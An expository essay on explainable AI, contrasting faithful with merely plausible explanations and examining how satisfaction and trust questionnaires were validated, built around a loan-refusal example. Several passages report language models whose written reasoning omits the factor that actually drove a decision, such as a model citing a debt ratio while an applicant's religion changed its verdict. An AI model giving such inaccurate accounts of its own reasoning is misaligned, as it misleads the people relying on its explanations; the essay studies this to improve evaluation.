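# Explanation satisfaction and trust questionnaires, and what they miss about faithfulness

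## What do faithfulness, satisfaction and trust mean when an AI system explains itself?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to show people why an AI system produced its output. Anyone can read a small decision tree and follow each test, but a neural network computes its answer using millions or billions of numerical weights, and a person learns almost nothing from looking at them. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which turn a model's output into something a person can understand, such as a marked-up document or a paragraph of reasons.

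The easiest way to judge an explanation is to ask the people who read it. Researchers show them an explanation and have them rate their satisfaction with it, their understanding of the system and their trust in the system. Explanation satisfaction here means the degree to which users feel that they understand the AI system being explained. Perceived understanding is a person's own report of how well they understand the system, which may differ from what a test would show. Both describe the reader, and are easily confused with whether the explanation is true of the model.

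### The main forms of explanation

Highlighted inputs are probably the most familiar form of explanation. The method scores each part of the input for importance, such as each word of a film review or each field of a form, and marks the parts that score highest. It may get the scores by removing or altering one part at a time, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. Other methods explain a decision by showing similar cases. For a refused loan, the explanation might be a handful of earlier applicants with similar records whom the model also refused.

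An explanation can also be a stated rule, such as "refuse if debts exceed half of income". Sometimes the rule is the model itself. In other cases the model is far more complicated and researchers have fitted simple rules to imitate it, so the rules explain the model only as accurately as they imitate it. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 methods, calls explanations post-hoc if an outside procedure adds them after the prediction, and built-in if the model produces them along with it.

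An explanation can also be prose written by a language model, sometimes about another system's decision. In one sample from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote an explanation for an applicant who was refused a loan. The explanation gives the credit risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%. It attributes this mainly to the length of the loan, which was 48 months compared with an average of about 18 for approved applicants, and secondly to a low checking account balance. It ends with advice to ask for a shorter loan.

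In other cases the language model explains its own answer, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, which is the steps it writes out before answering. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such self-explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. It argues this partly on the grounds that the model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no separate access to whatever led to that answer.

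### Two explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model decides largely by postcode. It refuses an applicant who would have been approved with a different postcode, but not with a higher income or a better payment history. The bank could send her a letter that gives the postcode as the main reason, which would be accurate but sound odd and perhaps offensive. A letter citing low income and an uneven payment history would sound like a typical letter from a bank, even though it would be false.

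US law already distinguishes faithful explanations from satisfying ones. Lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of this rule, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of a car in the Bureau's example, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

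One purpose of requiring lenders to give reasons is to discourage discrimination. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are divided by race. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a lender free to give unfaithful reasons could name an innocuous one when it had actually based its decision on a protected characteristic. A 2026 rule kept the US credit regulation's duty to give reasons but removed its "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could count as discrimination because of its results.

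### Faithfulness and plausibility

The postcode letter is faithful, and the income letter is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to humans. They trace this distinction in part to Herman's earlier work on descriptive and persuasive explanations. Some researchers call faithfulness "fidelity".

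An explanation can be faithful without being convincing, or the reverse, and Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of each. A copy of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it is useless to any reader. Someone could also ask readers which factors they would weigh if the decision were theirs, then present their answers as an account of how the model works. The readers will find this account entirely convincing, though it has nothing to do with the model.

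Ideally, an explanation is both plausible and faithful. A plausible but unfaithful one can mislead people. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. An obviously broken explanation might at least put the judge on guard.

Something close to the loan example happens with real models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in roles that included loan officer, varying one detail of an application at a time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its written reasoning did not cite religion in either case. Both times it cited the same debt-to-income ratio, first as an insurmountable concern and then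 as one that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved minority-religion applicants 3.7 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. The effect is small, but nobody would find it by reading the reasons, which are the sort a loan officer gives.

A language model's written explanations can carry real information about the model in general. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a language model's behaviour more accurately when given its explanations, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. An explanation can still leave out the factor that made the difference in a particular decision.

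How would anyone check? The usual approach is to alter the input and watch the model. Let s(x) be the strength of the model's support for its decision on application x, and let R be the set of inputs that the explanation names. Two common measures, both of which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, are:

- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R). If the explanation names what mattered, support for the decision should fall a long way when those inputs disappear, so a high value counts as faithful.
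- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone). If the explanation names what mattered, those inputs should be enough to hold the decision up, so here a low value counts as faithful.

The bank's model still predicts refusal when the postcode is the only input, but not when the postcode is removed. Removing income and payment history doesn't change the prediction, and those two inputs alone aren't enough to produce it.

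Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They also illustrate the problem with a loan notice. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. A standard method splits the joint effect evenly, assigning 2 points each to short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either short history or heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either reason on the notice. Whether the notice is faithful depends on whether it claims to divide responsibility fairly or to identify the change that would help the applicant most.

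Faithfulness has no single agreed measure, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating it as a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. The income letter is still unfaithful, because correcting the factors it names would not change the refusal. That is a much more serious fault than dividing credit between real causes in a disputable way.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

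Much of the interest in explanations comes from the hope that they will make people trust AI systems. According to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), the most common definition of trust in the field comes from Lee and See's work on automation. They define trust as the attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals where there is uncertainty and something to lose. A loan officer who will answer for bad loans can trust or distrust the bank's model in this sense, but a volunteer who clicks through made-up applications for a small fee arguably can't, because the volunteer loses nothing if the model is wrong.

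Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", a specific thing that people count on the system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The question "do you trust the model?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out what the model is being trusted to do. The bank's model might predict defaults rather well, if defaults cluster by neighbourhood, and still be incapable of judging applicants on their own records.

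Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice. It tends to go with trust, but only loosely. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, attribute the gap to what is at stake. Someone may trust a system a good deal and still do the job personally because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. Another person may follow advice without much trust in it, under time pressure or because everyone else does. A trust questionnaire and a record of what people did therefore cannot replace each other.

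Once these terms are separated, "explanations should increase trust" looks like a poor goal. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse at its job, and measuring trust again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system's performance. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Polish and accuracy may go together, since both cost money, but this user's trust would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change.

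The income letter works like the polished interface. An officer who reads it may come to trust the model to judge applicants on their records, but would trust it just as much if the bank switched to a model that really did so, because the letter would be the same. The postcode letter ought to lower that trust, and it succeeds if it does. Distrust can be warranted too, and it is desirable when a system cannot keep its contract. People misuse a system they trust too much and underuse a good one they trust too little.

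### What a questionnaire measures

Trust and satisfaction are states of mind, so researchers mostly measure them by asking people. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use questionnaires. These are usually built from Likert items, which are statements with an ordered set of answers. For example, "The explanation helps me understand why the system refused the loan" might have five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", scored 1 to 5. A scale is a group of such items about the same thing, and a person's score is usually the sum or average. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) explains that several items are better than one because they let researchers separate out the error peculiar to any single item.

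Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, ask two main things of a scale. Reliability is consistency: the same person in the same state should get about the same score again. Researchers can check this by giving the questionnaire twice, but more often they report Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting and measures how far the items rise and fall together. For k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score).

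If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If four items each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the total has a variance of 10 and alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.8. Boateng and colleagues give 0.70 as the usual threshold and prefer values between 0.80 and 0.95.

Validity is harder to define. *A Review of Key Likert Scale Development Advances* (Jebb, Ng and Tay, 2021) describes an older, more intuitive view that a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which requires that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. The rival view is that validity belongs to the interpretation of the scores, so one questionnaire can support one conclusion but not another. On both views, a scale can have a high alpha and still measure the wrong thing. For example, if the answers to four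 items all depend on how smoothly a letter reads, they will agree closely whatever the scale was meant to measure.

One way to gather evidence of validity is to compare groups that ought to differ. Boateng and colleagues did this with a scale of household water insecurity in Kenya, and households with *E. coli* in their drinking water scored higher, as expected. A similar test for explanations would give some people the postcode letter and others the income letter, then compare their ratings. Readers of the income letter may be more satisfied, more confident that they understand the model and more willing to trust it than readers of the postcode letter, who learned the truth. A researcher who chooses explanation methods by their ratings would then choose the one that produced the income letter, and the questionnaire data would not reveal the mistake.

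## What do the questionnaires ask, and how were they validated?

Whether a questionnaire could catch the bank's false letter depends partly on its wording and on what researchers tested it against. If no item concerns the truth of the explanation, a reader who suspects it is false cannot record that suspicion. A scale that separates clear explanations from muddled ones may not separate true ones from false ones. Few items in the scales below are even loosely about faithfulness, and in most of the validation studies the bad examples had other, more obvious flaws.

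### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, one of the most widely used questionnaires about explanations, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They wrote it for an explainable AI research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, and offered it as one measure among several. It has eight statements, each scored from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals range from 8 to 40.

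Four of the statements are about the explanation's general quality: it helps the reader understand how the tool works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, and seems complete. Two are about use: the explanation tells the reader how to use the tool, and it serves the reader's goals. The last two are that the explanation shows how accurate the tool is and that it lets the reader judge when to trust the tool.

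Suppose a loan officer fills this in after reading the letter that gives low income as the reason. The officer could agree that the letter is clear, satisfying, detailed and apparently complete. The accuracy item is about the tool, so the officer can't use it to rate the accuracy of the explanation. The item about when to trust the tool comes closest to faithfulness, since a person with a false picture of the model can't really judge when to trust it. But the officer can only report feeling able to judge, and a convincing false letter may produce that feeling just as easily as a true one would.

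Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a checklist of seven yes-or-no questions for independent researchers to apply to other people's explanations. The checklist covers nearly the same topics as the satisfaction scale. It has no question about faithfulness, though one would have fit because a researcher, unlike most users, might be able to inspect the model.

#### How the researchers chose the items

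The scale began with nine items. To find out whether these were the right ones, Hoffman and colleagues gave them to people at a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers and received 35 responses. Each person marked each item as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The researchers then calculated a content validity ratio, which in their version comes to

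ratio = 2p − 1,

where p is the share of raters who called an item essential or useful. The ratio is 1 if everybody did and 0 if half did. It averaged 0.60 among the computer scientists but only 0.43 among people with doctorates, which means that about 72% of their ratings were favourable. The paper cites 0.50 as the critical value, then accepts the lower figure as reasonably high agreement in view of the sample size.

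Many raters found the item stating that the explanation contained irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation, so a person who agrees with everything on the final scale gets the top score. The exercise established which of the nine candidate items specialists regarded as part of satisfaction, but none of those items was about whether the explanation was true.

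Hoffman and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 but don't say whose answers it comes from. If it comes from the 35 specialists, it describes their opinions about the items, not how users respond to explanations. The alpha is also hard to reconcile with the reported average correlation of 0.71 between items. Eight items with similar variances and that correlation would have an alpha of about 0.95, while an alpha of 0.86 would need a correlation of only about 0.43. The items may well be consistent with one another, but the two figures can't both describe the same eight items if they were calculated in the usual way.

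#### The test with good and bad explanations

The most relevant test compared good explanations with bad ones. Experts wrote the good ones, which covered how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at Hoffman's own institute, rated explanations on the scale. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00.

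The first of these averages is impossible, since eight items scored up to 5 can total at most 40. Nine items could total 45, so perhaps the volunteers filled in the original nine-item version, although the paper says they used the scale produced by the item selection.

The test statistic is wrong too. The paper prints F(1, 6) = .455 with p < .08. Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two kinds of explanation really earned the same ratings, and an F of 0.455 would put it at about 0.5. The printed means and standard deviations (3.40 and 11.46) allow a check. If each kind of explanation had four raters, which fits the 6 in F(1, 6), then

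t = (42.75 − 30.00) ÷ √((3.40² + 11.46²) ÷ 4) ≈ 2.13,

and F, which is the square of t in this case, is about 4.55. That gives a p of about 0.08, so somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. The reported effect size, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations, also comes out right on this assumption. It is a large effect, but an estimate from eight people is very uncertain, and the result misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoffman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their analyses show the scale to be valid.

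The bad explanations were bad in different ways. The one about phones mostly lacks detail. The one about cruise control mixes jargon with false claims, such as that the device holds the speed of the engine constant, when it actually holds the speed of the car constant. According to the one about hurricane forecasting, computers look up past hurricanes that started in the same place and predict the path that most of them took. This is coherent and easy to follow but largely false, because forecasters rely on simulations of the atmosphere.

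So the materials did include something close to a plausible but unfaithful explanation, but the paper gives no separate ratings for it. It analyzes only two of the three topics and doesn't identify them, so the hurricane text may have been left out. Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI systems, because a junior researcher at a technical institute may already know how a phone finds its location, whereas a loan officer has no such background knowledge about the bank's model.

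#### The journal version

The journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), prints the satisfaction scale without the alpha, the specialists' ratings, the means or the F value, so most of these numerical problems don't appear in it. It describes the group's own evaluations as small-scale and calls for more psychometric research. It adds a warning that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

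The 2023 version of the scale has seven items. It leaves out the item about when to trust the tool and when not to, which was the closest to faithfulness. The scoring may also have changed, perhaps by accident. In 2018 strong agreement earned 5 points, but the 2023 text describes a scale from 1 to 5 and lists strong agreement first, so a reader could reasonably think a low score is good. Anyone comparing satisfaction totals across studies needs to know which version each study used and in which direction it was scored.

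Later researchers have sometimes overstated what this work established. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024), in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality*, say the satisfaction scale passed evaluations of content, construct and discriminant validity, but do not mention the eight volunteers. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the 2018 paper as a source of established questionnaires for "explanation faithfulness", but none of the scales recommended in the 2018 paper has an item on faithfulness.

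### Trust scales

A false explanation might reduce people's trust in a system even if it satisfies them, and a trust scale could detect that. The most common trust scale in AI research comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000 for automation in general. They collected words and phrases that people connect with trust and distrust, grouped them, and wrote a statement for each of the twelve groups. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

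Seven of the statements are positive, such as "I can trust the system" and "The system is dependable". The five negative ones include "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". The negative statements can record unfaithfulness only if the respondent already knows about it. A loan officer who learned that the income letter was false would surely agree that the system was deceptive, but reading the letter would not help the officer discover that it was false.

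#### One attitude or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as two ends of a single dimension, because the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data, with correlations of about −0.95. On this view, researchers should reverse the scores on the negative items and average all twelve items. Scharowski and colleagues tested the single-dimension view with 1,485 participants. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance how many underlying attitudes produce the answers, then measure how well that model reproduces the correlations between items. Of their three measures of fit, RMSEA and SRMR estimate how badly the model fits, and CFI estimates how much better it fits than a model in which the items are unrelated.

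| Measure | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or below | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or above | 0.887 | 0.952 |

Two factors fit better than one on every measure, though the RMSEA is still well outside the acceptable range. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but far from Jian's figure. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the two separately and not combining them. They acknowledge that the five negative items could also behave as a separate group simply because people sometimes misread or skip over negatively worded statements.

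Separating distrust from trust matters for explanations because a single average may give an officer who has good reason to distrust the model the same middling score as one who doesn't know what to make of it. Researchers seem to have paid little attention to distrust so far. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report it.

#### What the large validation study tested

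Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether scores on the scale differed between trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. Preliminary work led by one of the team couldn't test this because it used a real estate valuation AI that always behaved in a trustworthy way. In the new study, each participant watched two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, in which one system worked properly and the other failed. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing.

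Participants gave the working chatbot an average of 4.57 out of 7 for trust and 2.31 for distrust. The failing chatbot averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. The results for the car were similar. These differences are very large, and both scores are internally consistent (alpha was 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust), so this is a good validation study by the standards of this field.

The study validates the scale only for failures that people can see. The chatbot's error was obvious to anyone who has seen a clear sky. The study does not describe any explanations by the AI, and it had no system that produced acceptable outputs for bad reasons. To someone reading its letters, the bank's model looks much like the working chatbot. To validate the scale for unfaithfulness, researchers would need a comparison like the one between the two loan letters, where only the explanation differs.

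#### A trust scale for explainable AI

Hoffman and colleagues recommended a separate trust scale for explainable AI, which they put together from older ones. Its eight items include confidence in the tool, the predictability of its outputs, its speed, and whether it can do better than a novice. One item reads "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Strong agreement earns the highest trust score on this item, but almost no real system is always correct, so a person whose trust matched the system's performance would score lower.

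They did not test this scale before recommending it. They argued that it was reliable because most of its items overlap with Jian's and its items resemble those of another reliable scale, and they assumed its content validity on similar grounds. These arguments aren't enough, because a new mix of old items needs its own test. Later tests with real answers supported the scale, but only after the testers dropped one item.

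Hoffman and colleagues also dropped the items most relevant to unfaithfulness. They thought that Jian's statements about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and wariness "all seem to be asking the same thing", and kept only the one about being wary. They also reviewed Schaefer's 2013 scale for robots, in which people estimate what percentage of the time the machine will "tell the truth". They classed this item as suitable for explainable AI but did not include it.

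Madsen and Gregor's scale, an older one in their review, dates from 2000 and is for computer systems that help people make decisions. Unlike the recommended scale, it includes statements about how the system works among its 25 items, such as "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions" and "The system correctly uses the information I enter". These statements can be false, unlike a feeling of satisfaction. An officer who believes the income letter will probably agree with both, and will be wrong at least about the first. A researcher who knew how the model worked could mark the answers right or wrong, but researchers who use the scale to measure trust count agreement as trust whether or not the officer is right.

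Hoffman and colleagues intended their trust scale for people with considerable experience using a system, and advised against using it right after an explanation. They would also prefer researchers to measure trust repeatedly, because it changes as people encounter surprises. Researchers would have to redesign many comparisons of explanations to follow this advice.

### Scales for understanding and for whole conversations

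Holzinger and colleagues' System Causability Scale, from 2020, has ten items and is modelled on a well-known software usability questionnaire. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, the items cover, among other things, whether explanations are timely, detailed, complete and easy to understand. Wijekoon and colleagues note that the scale's only validation was one small pilot study in medicine.

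Silva and colleagues drew on this scale, Hoffman's work and the usability questionnaire for a much longer survey of 30 items. Several items look like direct questions about faithfulness. For instance, participants rate whether they could "repeat the steps that the agent took" and whether most people could accurately reproduce its decision-making process. If an explanation misdescribes those steps, a participant who claims to be able to repeat them is mistaken, but the survey records the claim without having participants repeat the steps.

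In this study there were no steps to repeat, because there was no model behind the virtual agent that advised the 286 participants on multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote all the agent's explanations themselves to keep the quality high, which is reasonable for comparing formats such as decision trees and highlighted features. But without a model, no explanation could be faithful or unfaithful. When the researchers had the agent give a wrong answer, they wrote an explanation to support that answer.

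The scores are another reason for caution, because participants who saw no explanations still averaged 158 on a survey with totals from 30 to 210. That is more than 5 out of 7 per item, on a questionnaire with statements such as "The explanations were useful". Those who saw the agent's probability for each possible answer averaged 145. Explanations of what would have had to be different for another answer to win had the highest average, 177, and were the only format to score significantly above no explanation. Silva and colleagues argue for the survey's validity partly from its correlation of 0.56 with Jian's trust scale. But the two could correlate because both reflect a general liking for the agent, and the survey also correlated at 0.43 with ratings of how kind, friendly and intelligent the agent seemed.

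#### The XEQ Scale

Wijekoon and colleagues designed the XEQ Scale ("XAI Experience Quality", where XAI means explainable AI) for exchanges in which a person asks a system several questions and gets a different explanation for each. They pooled 33 items from Hoffman's scales and the System Causability Scale, added seven about interaction, and merged duplicates to leave 32. Thirteen experts then judged how relevant and clear each item was, which reduced the scale to 18 items. All 13 agreed on the relevance of only four of the 18, while the usual target is unanimity on 80% of items. Average agreement was 88%, just short of a target of 90%.

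The next stage had 238 participants, far more than Hoffman's eight volunteers. Each played either a student choosing courses or a welfare applicant, and used either a good version of the explanation system or a deliberately bad one. The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the bad ones 58. Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, and when 35 participants answered again four weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76.

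However, it is evidence about the faults that the researchers built into the bad versions. These versions offered less variety, gave explanations that didn't suit what the user wanted to know or already knew, and did little to keep the user engaged. The planned faults did not include false explanations. Even for the planned faults, the scale was fairly imprecise for judging individual responses. A classifier trained on people's answers correctly identified which version they had seen 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

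One of the 18 items is about whether the explanations were consistent with each other. It might detect unfaithfulness in a system that contradicts itself over the course of a conversation, which no item on the satisfaction scale could do, but it would miss a system that gave the same false explanation every time.

A faithful explanation of a bad model would score poorly on other items. Respondents rate whether the information showed them that the system performs well, whether they feel confident about using it, and whether the experience matched their expectations. They also rate the statement "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system." If the postcode letter surprises the loan officer and lowers trust in the bank's model, as it should, it will lose points on all four items.

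### Single questions and altered questionnaires

Researchers often ask a single question instead of using a full scale. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI and found 24 that used a single question. Participants might rate how much they trusted an algorithm's predictions, or rank several agents by trust. Researchers also measure understanding with single questions. Silva and colleagues had participants rate their understanding and agreement on one item each after every question, but left these ratings out of the main results because they came from single items.

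A single question is quick to answer, and sometimes it is all a busy participant will tolerate. But researchers can't calculate Cronbach's alpha from it, because the formula divides by the number of items minus one, which is zero for a single question. A participant who confidently misunderstands the model can also give the maximum rating for understanding, and there is no second item to reveal the mistake.

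Vereschak and colleagues found 32 papers that used multi-item trust questionnaires, 21 different ones in all. Jian's scale was among the most common, appearing in 11 papers. In 19 of the 32, researchers altered the original questionnaire, for example by replacing "system" with "decision aid" or by leaving out questions. Eight of the 19 didn't say what they had changed, and none validated the changes. Only 14 of 34 papers reported any psychometric statistics from their own data, such as Cronbach's alpha.

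Small wording changes may be harmless, and writing "chatbot" in a study of a chatbot is understandable, but each change weakens the link to whatever validation the original had. Jian's scale was validated for automation in general, and Scharowski and colleagues tested a version that replaced "system" with "AI". A study that replaces "system" with "explanation" changes what participants are asked to rate.

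In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of describing an image classifier to 196 people. One group saw only its accuracy figures, while the other also saw a map of the data that marked the images the classifier was uncertain about. Both groups then filled in German versions of the satisfaction scale and of Jian's trust scale, with the trust items reworded to be about the explanation. They lost one trust item to a technical error. The last satisfaction item also changed, from whether the explanation helps people judge when to trust the system to whether it lets them know how trustworthy the system is. Alpha was 0.75 for satisfaction and 0.68 for distrust, which was just below the usual threshold of 0.70.

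This rewriting produced the statement "This explanation is misleading," which comes closer to describing unfaithfulness than any other in these questionnaires. The two groups did not differ in satisfaction or trust, but the people who saw the picture showed somewhat more distrust of the explanation (p = 0.07). Newen and colleagues suspect that these people found the picture obscure because it takes longer to understand than a pair of percentages. If so, the distrust items measured how difficult the explanation was. The researchers did not make either explanation false, so they did not test whether people would call a false one misleading.

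## Why can a rating fail to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

Most of the validation studies used bad explanations with obvious faults, but there is an argument that a better study or better items wouldn't fix the problem, at least while respondents know nothing about the model beyond the cases they are shown. The argument holds however the items are worded, even for a perfectly reliable scale with thousands of respondents.

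### Two models, one letter

A rating g(x, y, e, h) can depend on the application x, the model's decision y, the explanation e, and the person h who gives the rating, including that person's beliefs about banks. Faithfulness also depends on f, the computation that led from x to y. The rater does not see f, so it can affect the rating only through the decision and the explanation. So if two models give the same decisions with the same explanations, the same person will rate them the same.

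The bank could use either of two simple models. The postcode model rejects every applicant from the south side of town. The record model rejects any applicant who earns under $40,000 and has missed at least two payments.

| Applicant | Side of town | Income | Missed payments | Postcode model | Record model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north | $71,000 | 0 | approve | approve |
| B | north | $38,000 | 0 | approve | approve |
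| C | south | $29,000 | 3 | refuse | refuse |
| D | south | $34,000 | 2 | refuse | refuse |
| E | south | $75,000 | 0 | refuse | approve |

A loan officer reviews the first four applications. The letter to C gives low income and missed payments as the reasons. This is true if the bank uses the record model, under which C would get the loan with a higher income or a clean payment record, but false if the bank uses the postcode model. Suppose the officer rates the letter 4 out of 5 in both cases. A researcher who accepts letters rated 4 or above will then accept it even when it is false, and a researcher with a stricter cut-off will reject it even when it is true. Asking more officers would give a more precise estimate of the average rating, but that average is the same for both models.

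Where income varies by neighbourhood, two such models will agree on most applicants, so a study that shows each participant a dozen cases may easily include none where the models disagree.

We can expect the two models to come with different letters only if the explanation method is faithful, which the rating was supposed to establish. A faithful method would examine the model and name the postcode when the bank used the postcode model, so the officer would be rating a different letter. But a language model that has learned what refusal letters look like might write C the same letter whichever model the bank used.

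Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a related point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* about the simplified replicas that researchers build to study a language model. Researchers count a replica as faithful if its outputs match the original's, so two mechanisms with the same outputs in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the replica correspond to nothing in the original. The loan officer has less evidence than these researchers, because the officer sees only a handful of outputs and doesn't choose the inputs.

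### The case against human judgement

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's judgements of how good an explanation is. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to grade against. People's judgements measure plausibility instead. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude tests based on the right answers to the task, since a method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

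Lyu and colleagues accept this and apply it to the common practice of comparing the words a method highlights with the words people marked as important. The comparison would be evidence about faithfulness only if models reasoned as people do, and in that case nobody would need the explanations. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to all measures that check explanations against prior knowledge, because that knowledge is independent of the model.

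Low ratings are ambiguous too. An officer who finds the postcode letter absurd can't tell whether the letter is false or the model really does something absurd. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier whose explanation highlights "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The explanation may be wrong, or the classifier may have picked up a quirk of its training data, and an auditor can't tell which from a low rating.

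### Three assumptions about faithfulness

If researchers can't use human judgement, they need another idea of what makes an explanation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind the existing tests without defending them.

Under the Model Assumption, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions.

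The loan example is consistent with the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning. The assumption covers predictions on all possible inputs, and the postcode model and the record model disagree about applicant E, although they agreed on everything the officer saw. Someone who accepts the assumption can therefore still say that the models reason differently, so the letter can be faithful to one and not the other.

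It is doubtful that models with the same outputs must share the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues point out that sorting algorithms all return the same sorted list but get there by different steps, so it would be odd to explain them all the same way. If they are right, the problem with ratings is worse, because even an officer who saw the models' decisions on every possible application could not tell some pairs of models apart.

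The Prediction Assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method should therefore give similar explanations for those decisions. Lyu and colleagues also doubt this assumption. A model could label two nearly identical photographs "cat" based on the shape of the body in one and the shape of the ears in the other.

The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Both highlighting and tests that delete the highlighted parts depend on this assumption. It fails for the loan notice that Shanklin and colleagues describe, in which a short credit history and heavy use of credit raised the applicant's risk score only in combination.

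### Ways around the argument

An officer who saw enough decisions might catch the false letter. If E, with an income of $75,000 and no missed payments, received a letter about low income, the officer would surely notice. But the officer may have to see many decisions before a case like this appears. If the two models disagree on 2% of applications, the chance that n random cases include at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 33% for 20 cases and 87% for 100.

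Seeing E's application may not help either if E's letter gives a different reason, such as a short time at the current address. A system that writes free-form text can give a plausible reason for almost any refusal. In the experiment on religion by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 cited the same debt-to-income ratio to justify opposite decisions, and only someone who read both replies would have noticed the inconsistency.

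An officer who does catch a contradiction has worked out what one letter implies about another applicant and compared that with the decision that applicant received. This amounts to a prediction test, and it would be simpler to run one and record the answers. Also, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, one clear contradiction can disprove faithfulness, but proving it would mean checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

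Some raters know the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful. An engineer who wrote the postcode rule would see at once that the income letter was false, though Jacovi and Goldberg would say the engineer may not need the letter. This exception to the claim that people can't judge faithfulness is not very useful, because nobody knows a large neural network in this way. General expertise is no substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which even experts trusted explanations too readily.

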